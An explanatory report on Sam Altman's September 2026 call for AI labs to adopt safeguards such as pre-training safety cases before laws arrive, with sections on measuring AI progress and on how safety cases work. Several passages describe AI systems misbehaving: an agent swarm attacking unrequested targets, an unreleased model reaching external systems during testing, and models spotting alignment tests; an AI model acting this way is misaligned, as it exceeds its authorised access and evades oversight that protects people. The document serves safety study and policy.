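# Sam Altman's call for AI labs to apply safeguards without waiting for laws

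## What Altman said in September 2026 and what prompted it

On September 14, 2026, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote on X that AI companies should start giving the public grounds for confidence that their work is safe, and that they don't need to wait for a new law or an antitrust exemption. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is one of the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models. Others include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. They compete hard, and a lab that slows down for safety risks falling behind the rest.

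Two days earlier, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), had called on the whole industry to slow the growth of its models' capabilities. This is now usually called "pacing", which means increasing AI capabilities more slowly than possible so that safeguards keep up, without halting development. Altman had agreed in a short post the same day. On September 14 he said more about what OpenAI was doing about it and what he wanted from other people.

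Press accounts differ on the day of Altman's post. A Bloomberg report in Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026), puts it on Sunday, while Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman*, puts it early on Monday. Time zones probably explain the difference, since the first Indian stories appeared late on Monday morning, when it was still Sunday night in California.

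### The claims in the post

Altman began by arguing that people deserve some assurance that American AI companies will behave responsibly, especially because progress has sped up so sharply. Kanchwala's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, the fullest account of the post, quotes him as writing that "every frontier lab must deliver on this" and that otherwise nobody at the labs has a reason to come to work.

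He then said, as Constantin quotes him, that OpenAI would like "a federal framework that sets consistent safety requirements for frontier AI". But he did not think the company needed legislation or an antitrust exemption "to begin the work of providing this confidence".

Antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that restrain competition, such as deals to fix prices or limit output. If several labs promised one another to train new models more slowly, a court might treat them as a cartel. Amodei had therefore asked the US government for an antitrust exemption, also called a waiver, which would permit the labs to make an agreement that the law might otherwise forbid.

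Altman's sentence makes a narrow claim. A single lab can test its own models, write down why it believes a training run is safe, and admit an auditor without anyone's permission, and these steps all help to provide confidence. Altman did not claim that rival labs could agree on a common speed without an exemption. He and Amodei therefore disagree less than the contrast between "we need a waiver" and "we need not wait for one" would suggest. Amodei wrote only that "some forms of coordination" are legally difficult and will need government support, and he immediately committed Anthropic to the one step it could take by itself.

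In the post, Altman also criticized the labs' existing safety frameworks. A safety framework is a lab's own written policy on which safeguards it must apply at each level of model capability. When tests show that a model has reached a given level, the lab must put the matching safeguards in place before going further. OpenAI has its Preparedness Framework and Anthropic its Responsible Scaling Policy. Altman wrote that these frameworks had served their purpose but had dealt mainly with deploying finished models, and much less with what happens while a lab is still developing them.

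The distinction matters because a model can do damage before anyone releases it. Labs now give models tools during training and testing, and an unfinished model with access to other computers can already misuse that access. Five days before Altman's post, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane (2026), wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the company was expanding its monitoring of models during "tool-enabled training and evaluations". Lehane also wrote that the Preparedness Framework already requires OpenAI to slow or stop developing or deploying systems it cannot sufficiently safeguard. On that reading, the older policy covered development, at least on paper, and Altman's complaint is about where the labs put their effort.

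His example of a newer tool was the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular activity is acceptably safe in a particular setting. He wrote that OpenAI now prepares "explicit safety cases" before frontier reinforcement learning runs that it expects to "significantly increase capability". A reinforcement learning (RL) run is a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and the training software adjusts it according to its scores. Labs use these runs to teach models to reason through hard problems and carry out long jobs with tools, so a large run can make a model noticeably more capable. OpenAI already carries out a review before release, in which staff decide whether the public may use a finished model. The safety case adds an earlier step, in which OpenAI has to justify creating the new capability before the run begins.

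Finally, Altman addressed speed, writing, "When we talk about 'pacing', we do not mean 'stopping'." He expected progress to stay rapid but conceded that safety cases and monitoring have real costs, and that pacing means moving more slowly than the company otherwise could. He wrote that this was worthwhile and that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness".

### What OpenAI took on, and what Altman left open

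Altman's statements commit OpenAI to less than they may seem to. The firmest one, on safety cases, only describes current practice. He accepted a slower pace in principle, without specifying a rate. On outside scrutiny, he wrote that OpenAI was "excited by ideas like independent auditors", which does not commit the company to using them. He had gone further two days earlier, when he said OpenAI would match Anthropic's promise to admit outside evaluators (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*).

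Altman said other labs must all provide the assurance he described. He hoped they would build on OpenAI's use of safety cases and develop their own versions, and he wanted shared standards on misalignment and monitoring. Misalignment is a model pursuing an objective in ways that violate what its developers intended or the limits they set. Monitoring is the automated and human review of what a model does during training, testing or use, to catch harmful behavior.

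Three omissions limit what an outsider can conclude from the post. First, Altman did not define which runs require a safety case. The trigger is OpenAI's own expectation that a run will raise capability "significantly", which he did not quantify, so a lab that expected a modest gain from each of five successive runs could complete all five without writing a case. Second, he did not say who would review the cases. A case written and approved by the team behind the run is worth much less than one that somebody with no stake in the run can reject. Third, he gave no example of a safety case that had delayed or changed a run. Lehane wrote that OpenAI would slow or stop when the risk was unacceptable, "as we have done before", but he gave no example either.

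Writing safety cases can still be useful, because a company that has to set out its argument before a run may find the weak point while there is still time to act. But the post doesn't show that the cases restrain OpenAI, only that the company says it writes them.

Several headlines went further than Altman's post. The Next Web ran Constantin's story as "Sam Altman says OpenAI won't wait for Congress to slow down AI". Altman declined to wait to start work on public confidence, and elsewhere in the post he accepted a slower pace. The headline therefore has some basis, but it joins the two statements into a promise of unilateral slowdown that he did not make. Business Today's *‘No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness’* (2026) omits the word "competitive" from the quotation, so a reader could suppose that Altman was defying the American government when he was writing about the pressure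 of competition.

President Donald Trump had rejected calls for a broad slowdown, arguing that America must keep its lead over China. Business Today noted that Altman's position put him at odds with Trump.

### The two dangers and the role of governments

Altman based his call on two ways that AI could go very badly. In one, humanity loses control of the future to AI. He called this "unacceptable" and concluded that safety techniques and alignment (making models pursue what their developers intend) must stay ahead of capabilities. In the other, too few people control AI. A person or company with an extraordinarily powerful system might use it to impose a worldview on everyone else, with results that he wrote "could be extremely dystopian". He argued that no single lab or country should gather that much power.

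Reducing one of these two risks can increase the other, which is presumably why Altman wrote of a "narrow middle path". Hindustan Times' *Sam Altman reveals ‘two ways AI progress could go very badly’* (2026) describes the path as one between moving too quickly and letting too much power accumulate. Handing all frontier work to one very cautious organisation might help keep AI under control, but it would create the concentration of power that Altman warned against. Spreading the work among many labs avoids this but gives each lab a reason to hurry.

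Voluntary safeguards address the loss of control better than the concentration of power. A lab that monitors its models well is less likely to lose control of them, but the lab still decides what counts as good monitoring. Lehane came close to admitting this when he wrote that frontier labs today "largely set their own rules for managing frontier risks", and he proposed democratically accountable standards and independent verification as the remedy. In the same statement, he wrote that AI-accelerated AI development "demands more than voluntary commitments". OpenAI's position in September was therefore that labs should act before laws are passed and that laws should follow, so Altman's post makes little sense as an argument against regulation.

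Altman thought government help was most clearly necessary for international coordination. A company can restrain itself, and with legal permission it might agree on restraint with domestic rivals, but it cannot negotiate with a foreign state or check whether laboratories there are keeping to a limit. Amodei had argued in his essay that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead those in authoritarian countries, above all China, or else the authoritarian countries will pull ahead. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, observed at the time that nobody in China was having a comparable change of heart.

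### From the July letter to the September posts

The chief executives got the idea of pacing AI development partly from their own staff. In late July, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI firms, including Amodei, signed a public letter on the subject, according to CBS News' *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development*. They wrote that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time", which asks for the means to slow down but not yet for a slowdown. Altman was meeting officials in Washington that week.

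By the end of August, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had published its investigation of the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident. Amodei describes the incident as a swarm of AI agents carrying out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack.

On September 6, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), published *An Alien Mind*, an essay on machines "meaningfully smarter than ourselves". Sloan (2026), in *Pacing consensus*, picked out its most consequential passage the same day. In it, Pachocki said he believed that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace until the industry had shared safety bars. Pachocki had therefore made the case for acting ahead of the law more than a week before Altman did.

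Two days after that essay, Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, publicly resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". In reply, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, confirmed that many researchers at the two labs believe AI could wipe out humanity, and he put the chance of that happening within a decade at more than 10% (Oreskovic, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*).

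Lehane's policy statement followed on September 9. OpenAI called on Congress to set mandatory national safety requirements, backed four California bills, and said it would advocate for compatible international standards. It also pledged to work with other labs on industry standards "with or without government support", the closest precedent for Altman's line about not waiting. Lehane said these standards would complement federal law, not replace it.

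The same week, Bloomberg reported, citing anonymous sources, that Altman had told OpenAI's staff the company was considering slowing its most advanced work, perhaps together with other labs, though it was unclear whether they would all agree. In a September 11 interview with Fortune, Altman said he did not think the industry could "push much further on capabilities" without more progress on alignment and on the ability to understand what a model is doing. He also called a 10% risk of catastrophe unacceptable. Asked why he did not meet with Amodei, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind to work out a plan, he answered, "I think that will happen." Oreskovic took this as a hint of a coming pact.

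Amodei's essay appeared the next morning, Saturday, September 12. He gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, chiefly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He wrote that this process, which he called recursive self-improvement, was starting to happen across the industry. Lehane had written three days earlier that *fully autonomous* recursive self-improvement was not happening, but the two men seem to differ mostly over how much human involvement the term allows. Amodei's second reason was the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident. It had done little harm, but he feared that within six to twelve months a more capable and equally misaligned swarm could take over much of the internet's infrastructure and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

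His plan has three steps, which he did not think the labs must take strictly in order:

- Each frontier lab admits embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access, who check whether the lab keeps its safety commitments and who look at training as well as finished models. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
- Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes agreement difficult.
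- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, so far as anyone can verify compliance.

Amodei also explained why he had seen little value in earlier proposals to pause. He wrote that models in 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about aligning powerful ones, and that nobody could say what a lab would do with the extra time. He considered current models far more useful to study, and he thought an additional year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. Like Altman two days later, he said that pacing does not mean halting training.

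The other chief executives responded within hours. According to Berkowitz's timeline, Musk endorsed the essay at about 11 a.m. Eastern time, Altman at 12:30 p.m. and Hassabis at 7 p.m., though Hassabis added that the details needed work. Altman wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", and added that this had been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI in recent weeks (Gupta, 2026, *Elon Musk, Sam Altman back Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's call*).

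Late that night David Sacks, a former Trump administration official who is well known in Silicon Valley, in effect dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to shape regulation in their own favor. Altman published his longer post about a day later. Whether or not he had Sacks in mind, his refusal to wait for legislation directly answers that challenge. He did not specify which runs count or who reviews them, and a sceptic like Sacks would ask for those details next.

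On Tuesday, September 15, Altman spoke at Dreamforce, a San Francisco conference held by the software company Salesforce. A second Bloomberg report, in Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman ‘Confident’ Industry Can Police AI Safety* (2026), quotes him as "very confident" in the ability of OpenAI, and of the industry, "to do this safely". Despite the headline's word "police", Altman expressed confidence that companies can develop AI safely, not that they can be trusted to enforce rules on themselves. OpenAI had asked Congress for binding rules only six days before. Altman sounded more optimistic than in the Fortune interview, but the two remarks are compatible if his confidence depends on the labs first doing the safety work that he had described on Friday as unfinished.

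Within a week, Altman's line about not waiting had appeared in an antitrust lawsuit, Stan (2026) reported on September 20 in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. The four consumers who brought the suit accuse OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google of having agreed to slow AI down.

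## Checking whether AI progress has steepened

Altman's call to act now rested partly on the premise that AI progress had sped up sharply. The evidence mostly supports this premise, but the most striking figures came out two months after he wrote, and researchers disagree about what caused them.

AI progress has steepened only if models now improve faster than they used to on the same measure. If the best score on a test rises by 5 points in one year, 5 in the next and 15 in the third, progress steepened in the third year. A new model that beats every older one does not prove that progress has steepened, since labs have been releasing better models for years.

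Whether progress appears to steepen also depends on the chart's scale. If the longest task a model can complete doubles in length every four months, the line gets steeper and steeper on a linear chart but is straight on a logarithmic one, where every doubling takes up the same height. Researchers usually chart task lengths on a logarithmic scale, so when they report an acceleration, they mean that the doublings have become more frequent.

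### The evidence Altman had in September

The most thorough public analysis available to Altman was *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, published in April 2026 by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI took four measures of capability, fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each record, and checked which curve best predicted the later results. Progress had sped up on three of the measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one score; METR's measurements of task length; and an index of mathematics tests. Two straight lines fitted best, one for older models and a steeper one for "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before they answer. Reasoning models jumped ahead when they arrived in 2024 and then improved two to three times as fast as older models.

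Epoch AI found no acceleration on the fourth measure, WeirdML. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code without outside tools, a kind of work that labs had not targeted with their recent RL. The other three measures focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where RL works well because a computer can check the answers. So Altman could point to a real acceleration, but it began in 2024 and may not extend to work that is harder to check.

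For anything newer, he relied on figures from inside the labs. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published eight days before his post, AI agents run by the company's research staff were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work by mid-August. Before June, the agents had done less work in total than the humans. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day, at the prices outside customers pay. OpenAI judged that it now had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

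These figures measure how much the staff use AI, which is a poor guide to how much faster the research goes. OpenAI warned that overall progress probably would not rise as fast as these measures. A person stepped in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully, and agents did very little of the high-level planning. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI's supply of computing power had also grown, so the agents may not be the cause.

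METR had urged caution about such numbers in July. METR (2026) cited an estimate from Anthropic's report on its model Claude Mythos Preview that AI made researchers about four times as productive, and an estimate from METR's own work that it made them about twice as productive. Anthropic and METR both advised readers not to rely on these estimates. Anthropic's staff were also merging eight times as many lines of code, but nobody knows how much research that represents. In METR's *Notes* that month, Thomas Kwa argued that, on standard economic assumptions, AI was plausibly making individual Anthropic researchers more than twice as productive.

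Pachocki's essay *An Alien Mind* had gone further, using internal results to support "a strong expectation" that the speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement. Outsiders could not check this claim at the time because Pachocki did not include the results. Altman reposted the essay and called it important, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

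### How pretraining loss works

On November 22, Pachocki released some of OpenAI's internal figures on pretraining. This is the first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous collection of text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen.

Raschka (2026) explains how loss is calculated in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, using the sentence "I really like chocolate". Researchers give the model the first three words and look up the probability it assigns to "chocolate". They do this for every token in the test text, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average the results. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 100% would have a loss of zero.

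Perplexity is e (about 2.718) raised to the power of the loss, so a loss of 1.00 gives a perplexity of 2.72, and a loss of 0.90 gives 2.46. A perplexity of 2.46 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.46 equally likely tokens. Lower values are better for both measures. OpenAI's chart uses the loss, labeled "log-perplexity".

A scaling law is a formula, which researchers fit to experiments, relating loss to the resources that go into training. A common form is:

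L = E + A / C^α

Here L is the loss, C is computing power (compute), and A and α are constants. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never wholly predictable. Since α is small, returns diminish. If, for simplicity, E is zero and each tenfold increase in compute removes a tenth of the loss, a lab that starts at 1.00 reaches 0.90 with ten times the compute, 0.81 with a hundred times and 0.73 with a thousand times. Each tenfold increase lowers the loss by less than the one before.

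Even a lab that multiplied its compute by ten every year would therefore see its models' loss fall a little more slowly each year. To make the loss fall faster, the lab would have to expand its compute faster than before or find better ways to train.

### OpenAI's record and METR's calculation

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) accepted that the perplexity figures would help competitors see where OpenAI stands, but thought shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify publishing the figures. He wanted labs to use perplexity in common safety standards, including limits on development. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI tested them all on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of their training.

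The losses below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The other two columns are calculated from these losses, and the last gives the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model assigned to the correct tokens.

| Model or range | Loss | Perplexity | Average probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
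| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Range in which OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | 50–51% |

Two days later, METR published its analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the losses, with the bend in February 2026, and excluded an unreleased internal model. Before the bend, loss fell by about 0.022 a year. Since then it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. A drop from 0.76 to 0.69 would take more than three years at the old rate and a little over five months at the new one.

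METR's ratio of seven is high largely because it compares a recent spurt with a period when progress had mostly stalled. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, pointed out that loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and began to improve again with GPT-5.3. Most of the earlier fall came between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, a step that took OpenAI about a year at most. Loss fell by 0.08 in that step, so the company had once before improved at half the present rate or more.

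The pseudonymous writer gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a mundane explanation for the spurt. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, solved the problem around March 2026, and could then apply two years of accumulated research at once, using compute it had not previously been able to exploit. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described that month's model as two years of research coming to fruition together. Such a catch-up would make loss drop quickly for a while even if AI had contributed nothing to the research. gw does not insist that this happened, but thinks METR should have treated it as the default explanation. The criticism is fair because catching up would produce the same bend in the trend as a lasting acceleration, and nine months of data are too few to distinguish them.

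The measurement is also open to doubt. OpenAI acknowledges that its test sample is small, and Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artifact. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the chart may not correct for this. If it doesn't, this would distort the older part of the record more than the recent fall. Ord also objected that newer models train on more code, so a test on code makes them look better than they are. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tested 19 publicly downloadable models on code, web text and a mixture of other material, and the results agreed closely. This weakens the objection, though OpenAI's models may differ.

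A larger problem is that the chart plots loss against time. Raschka would like to see loss plotted against training compute, which would help outsiders tell whether OpenAI learned to train more efficiently or just used more compute.

On December 4 Anthropic followed with its own loss curve, which also falls over time. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) called OpenAI's disclosure a valuable contribution. The two companies' numbers are hard to compare, as Mowshowitz had warned, because loss depends on the tokenizer and test text as well as the model.

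### The progress that loss does not record

Pretraining loss is measured before reinforcement learning, which has produced much of the progress since 2024. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3. GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had a score of 149, although their pretraining losses were about the same.

Ivanov estimated how much AI progress doesn't show up in loss. Among the 19 models, which came out between January 2025 and July 2026, he found that ECI scores rose by 6.9 points a year even when loss stayed the same. The best such models were improving by 13.3 points a year overall, so about half of the improvement (52%, with a margin from 35% to 75%) came without a change in loss. Loss can stall while models improve quickly, as it did at OpenAI from 2023 to late 2025.

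OpenAI's loss began falling seven times as fast in 2026, but ECI and a METR index called MCI have stayed on their earlier trends, so the faster fall does not mean that models are becoming capable seven times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR researchers suggested an explanation on December 5. They said the gap may arise because models differ in how much they gain from producing more output. A model could then predict text much better without a matching gain on tests that let it reason at length. METR presented this as a hypothesis, in a note that it had reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports.

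Loss also doesn't show which dangerous abilities a model has. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. A lab can forecast that its next model will reach a loss of 0.70 and still not know whether that model will be able to break into a bank. A steep fall in loss may, however, mean that monitoring is getting harder. Pachocki wrote in September that better pretraining was making models much smarter even without written-out reasoning, and reading that reasoning is OpenAI's main way of checking what a model is doing.

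### Finished work

Other researchers measure whether AI can do a whole job. In *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues gave AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort.

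That is a huge rise, but two scores are not enough to tell whether the rate of improvement changed. Anthropic's table also gives about 21% for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in early September. Across the three scores, the success rate rose by about 19 points in ten months and then by 20 in two. This looks like steepening, but another model may have beaten Astra's score earlier, and percentages like these tend to rise fastest in the middle of the range. Altman could have seen the index in September, but not the 41.3% score. The index scores only the finished product, so an agent that ignored instructions to leave certain files alone could still get full marks.

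METR measures how long a task AI agents can complete. Its staff time skilled people on a large set of tasks, then find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, called its 50% time horizon. AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast episode from January, discusses METR's figure of 4 hours 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. That is how long people need for the task, and the model may take much less time.

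Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), adding much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the original chart had time horizons doubling every four months, and some capabilities continue to grow exponentially. At that rate, a time horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes would grow eightfold in a year, to about 39 hours. This is extremely fast, but doubling at a constant pace is a straight line on METR's logarithmic chart, so it is evidence of sustained speed rather than new acceleration.

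The doubling time is more reliable than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, while a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. The reanalysis could not test whether METR gave the hardest tasks to its most skilled people, which could also affect the doubling time.

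Models did much worse on tasks that call for judgment. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These weaknesses matter for recursive self-improvement because choosing a research direction is more like these tasks than like writing code.

A model with a longer horizon can work unaided for longer, so it can also do more damage unaided. But METR measures success at assigned tasks, which doesn't show whether a model will keep to its limits. Testing for that is also becoming harder. METR researchers reported in November that recent models can increasingly tell alignment tests from capability tests, often because the setting looks fake.

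### How much AI speeds up AI research

In September, Amodei and Pachocki asserted that AI was speeding up its own development. By November, METR had examined that claim with unusually deep access to Anthropic, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. The published measurement uses an internal Anthropic version of ECI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, explaining that it could help other developers go faster.

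Even a doubling would imply that AI helps individual researchers enormously, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted material. Her reasoning runs as follows:

- Capabilities grow through more compute and through better methods. If compute grows no faster than before, methods must improve more than twice as fast to double the total, perhaps two to three times.
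- Better methods come from researchers' labor and from experiments, which also need compute. If the two matter equally and the compute for experiments is unchanged, the speed-up in labor must be the square of the speed-up in methods, so four to nine times.
- Researchers make the easy discoveries first. After months of faster progress the remaining ones are harder, which raises the figure to perhaps ten times.

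Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times, close to Cotra's result. Cotra calls her estimate very uncertain, and it depends heavily on the second step. If experiments mattered twice as much as labor, she would have to cube the speed-up in methods instead of squaring it, and her range would become 8 to 27 times.

Anthropic's safety framework sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". To meet it, capabilities must advance at twice the fastest sustained earlier rate, plausibly because of AI. In a filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already met it.

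The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist interprets the same acceleration differently in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), an ongoing page of short posts. In the public ECI scores, OpenAI's rate of progress doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's doubled in late 2025. Few people credited AI agents with the first doubling, because agents were not yet good enough. Anthropic's doubling could be the same gain from large-scale RL, arriving a year later.

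If AI agents are driving the acceleration, progress should speed up again in 2027 as the agents improve. If the cause was a one-time gain from RL, Anthropic should keep improving at its new rate. The public indexes had not steepened again by early December, which fits the RL explanation slightly better. But METR's researchers saw the redacted evidence and still thought AI was the main cause, and outsiders can't check whether that evidence justified their conclusion.

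## Writing a safety case before a training run

A lab has to decide whether to start a training run before anyone knows exactly what it will produce, because pretraining loss does not reveal a model's dangerous abilities. Altman wants labs to justify that decision with a safety case, a method engineers in other dangerous industries have used for decades.

### Safety cases in nuclear power and aviation

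Britain formally introduced safety cases in its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), a critique of AI safety cases from the University of York. A company that wants to run a British nuclear plant has to argue in writing that the plant is safe, and the regulator can refuse permission if it finds the argument unconvincing. An ordinary rulebook might specify the thickness of a pipe, and any plant with thick enough pipes would pass, but with a safety case the operator has to show why this particular plant, with this staff, is safe enough. The approach suits machines that are too unusual for a standard set of rules.

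The operator starts writing the safety case while designing the plant and keeps revising it until the plant closes for good. If engineers replace a cooling pump or find a crack, they have to check whether the case still holds.

The York researchers use aviation to explain why testing alone is not enough. An airliner is safe because engineers made careful choices throughout its design and then used tests to check them, not merely because it didn't crash during its test flights. Engineers test how propellers withstand a bird strike, for example, but the result is one step in a much longer argument for the aircraft's safety.

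### The parts of a case

Suppose a lab plans a three-week reinforcement learning run to teach a model to do long programming jobs. The table shows what its safety case might contain.

| Part | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Defines the activity and its setting | One three-week run on a closed network, with a fixed list of tools |
| Top claim | States the conclusion that reviewers must accept or reject | The run is acceptably unlikely to cause serious harm |
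| Sub-claims | Together imply the top claim | The model is unlikely to attempt a serious unauthorized act; safeguards will stop most attempts; staff can halt the run in time |
| Evidence | Supports each sub-claim | Tests of the current model; drills in which staff attack the safeguards; response times to past alerts |
| Assumptions | List what the authors rely on but have not shown | The model behaves the same way in tests and in the run; the safeguards do not share a weakness |
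| Approver | Names who may refuse, and on what grounds | The head of safety, who must refuse if any drill defeats all the safeguards |

The scope of a safety case is harder to define than it looks. *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) explains that engineers begin by drawing a boundary around the system. They can overlook risks they are responsible for if they draw it too tightly, or have to answer for things they can't control if they draw it too widely. In the example, a boundary around the model alone would leave out the computers that run the training software, where a weakness could matter as much as anything in the model.

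Long adds that engineers usually assure safety only for stated operating conditions and the intended use, leaving deliberate attacks aside. That simplification is risky for AI. A misaligned model may act like an attacker from inside the system the lab is trying to show is safe, so the safety case has to cover hostile behavior too.

A case also needs reasoning that connects its evidence to its claims. Feakins and colleagues criticize one template for an AI safety case because it uses only evidence to support the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack. A model might fail 50 hacking exercises, but the lab still has to explain why those exercises represent the attacks that matter, and why a more skilled user couldn't get better results from the same model.

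Labs have differed over whether their safety reviewers can refuse approval. *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition*, a comparison of the companies' policies, describes a Safety Advisory Group at OpenAI that evaluated models and reported to the company's leadership. At Google DeepMind, internal councils had to approve the response when a model reached an alert threshold. A lab's leaders can go ahead with a project against an adviser's recommendation, but not without a required approval.

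### Why a review before release comes too late

By the time a lab reviews a model for release, it has tested the model with tools and perhaps let staff use it for months. In August 2026, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that an unreleased OpenAI model had accessed external systems during internal cybersecurity testing. A release review could not have prevented this because nobody had yet proposed releasing the model. OpenAI tightened its controls and paused its largest planned RL run.

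OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published the day before eWeek's story, also disclosed early evidence that the upcoming model Astra might reach "Critical", the highest level of cyber capability in the company's Preparedness Framework. A model with such abilities is dangerous wherever it runs, including on the lab's own computers. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, similarly wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) that risks across the industry were now emerging earlier, during development.

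OpenAI's formal procedures did not yet fully provide for a safety case before training. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, the company uses its process for assessing and reducing the gravest risks on models it has released. The framework covers models in internal use only in some cases, where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that companies typically schedule evaluations during training as well as before and after deployment. But evaluations during training detect abilities that the model has already acquired. To write a safety case before the run, the lab has to work out in advance what it would do about those abilities.

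The earlier case is also harder to write, because the model does not exist yet. The lab can test the previous model, smaller experimental models, and the safeguards, but it has to forecast the rest. It can shorten the forecast by dividing the run into stages. It would write a case for the first week, test the partly trained model, and update the case before continuing.

### Three ways to argue that a model is safe

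Much of the research on AI safety cases builds on a framework that Joshua Clymer and colleagues published in 2024. They distinguished three kinds of argument: that a model cannot cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop it, and that it can be trusted not to try. They added a fourth kind for the future, in which people defer to the judgment of AI advisers that have earned credibility.

A developer can argue that a model's risk is acceptable because the model is unable to help cause serious damage. AISI researchers developed this argument for cyberattacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Buhl, Korbak and colleagues, 2024). The developer lists the ways the model could help cause such damage, chooses test tasks that stand in for the hard steps, and shows that the model fails them even when skilled testers try to get its best performance.

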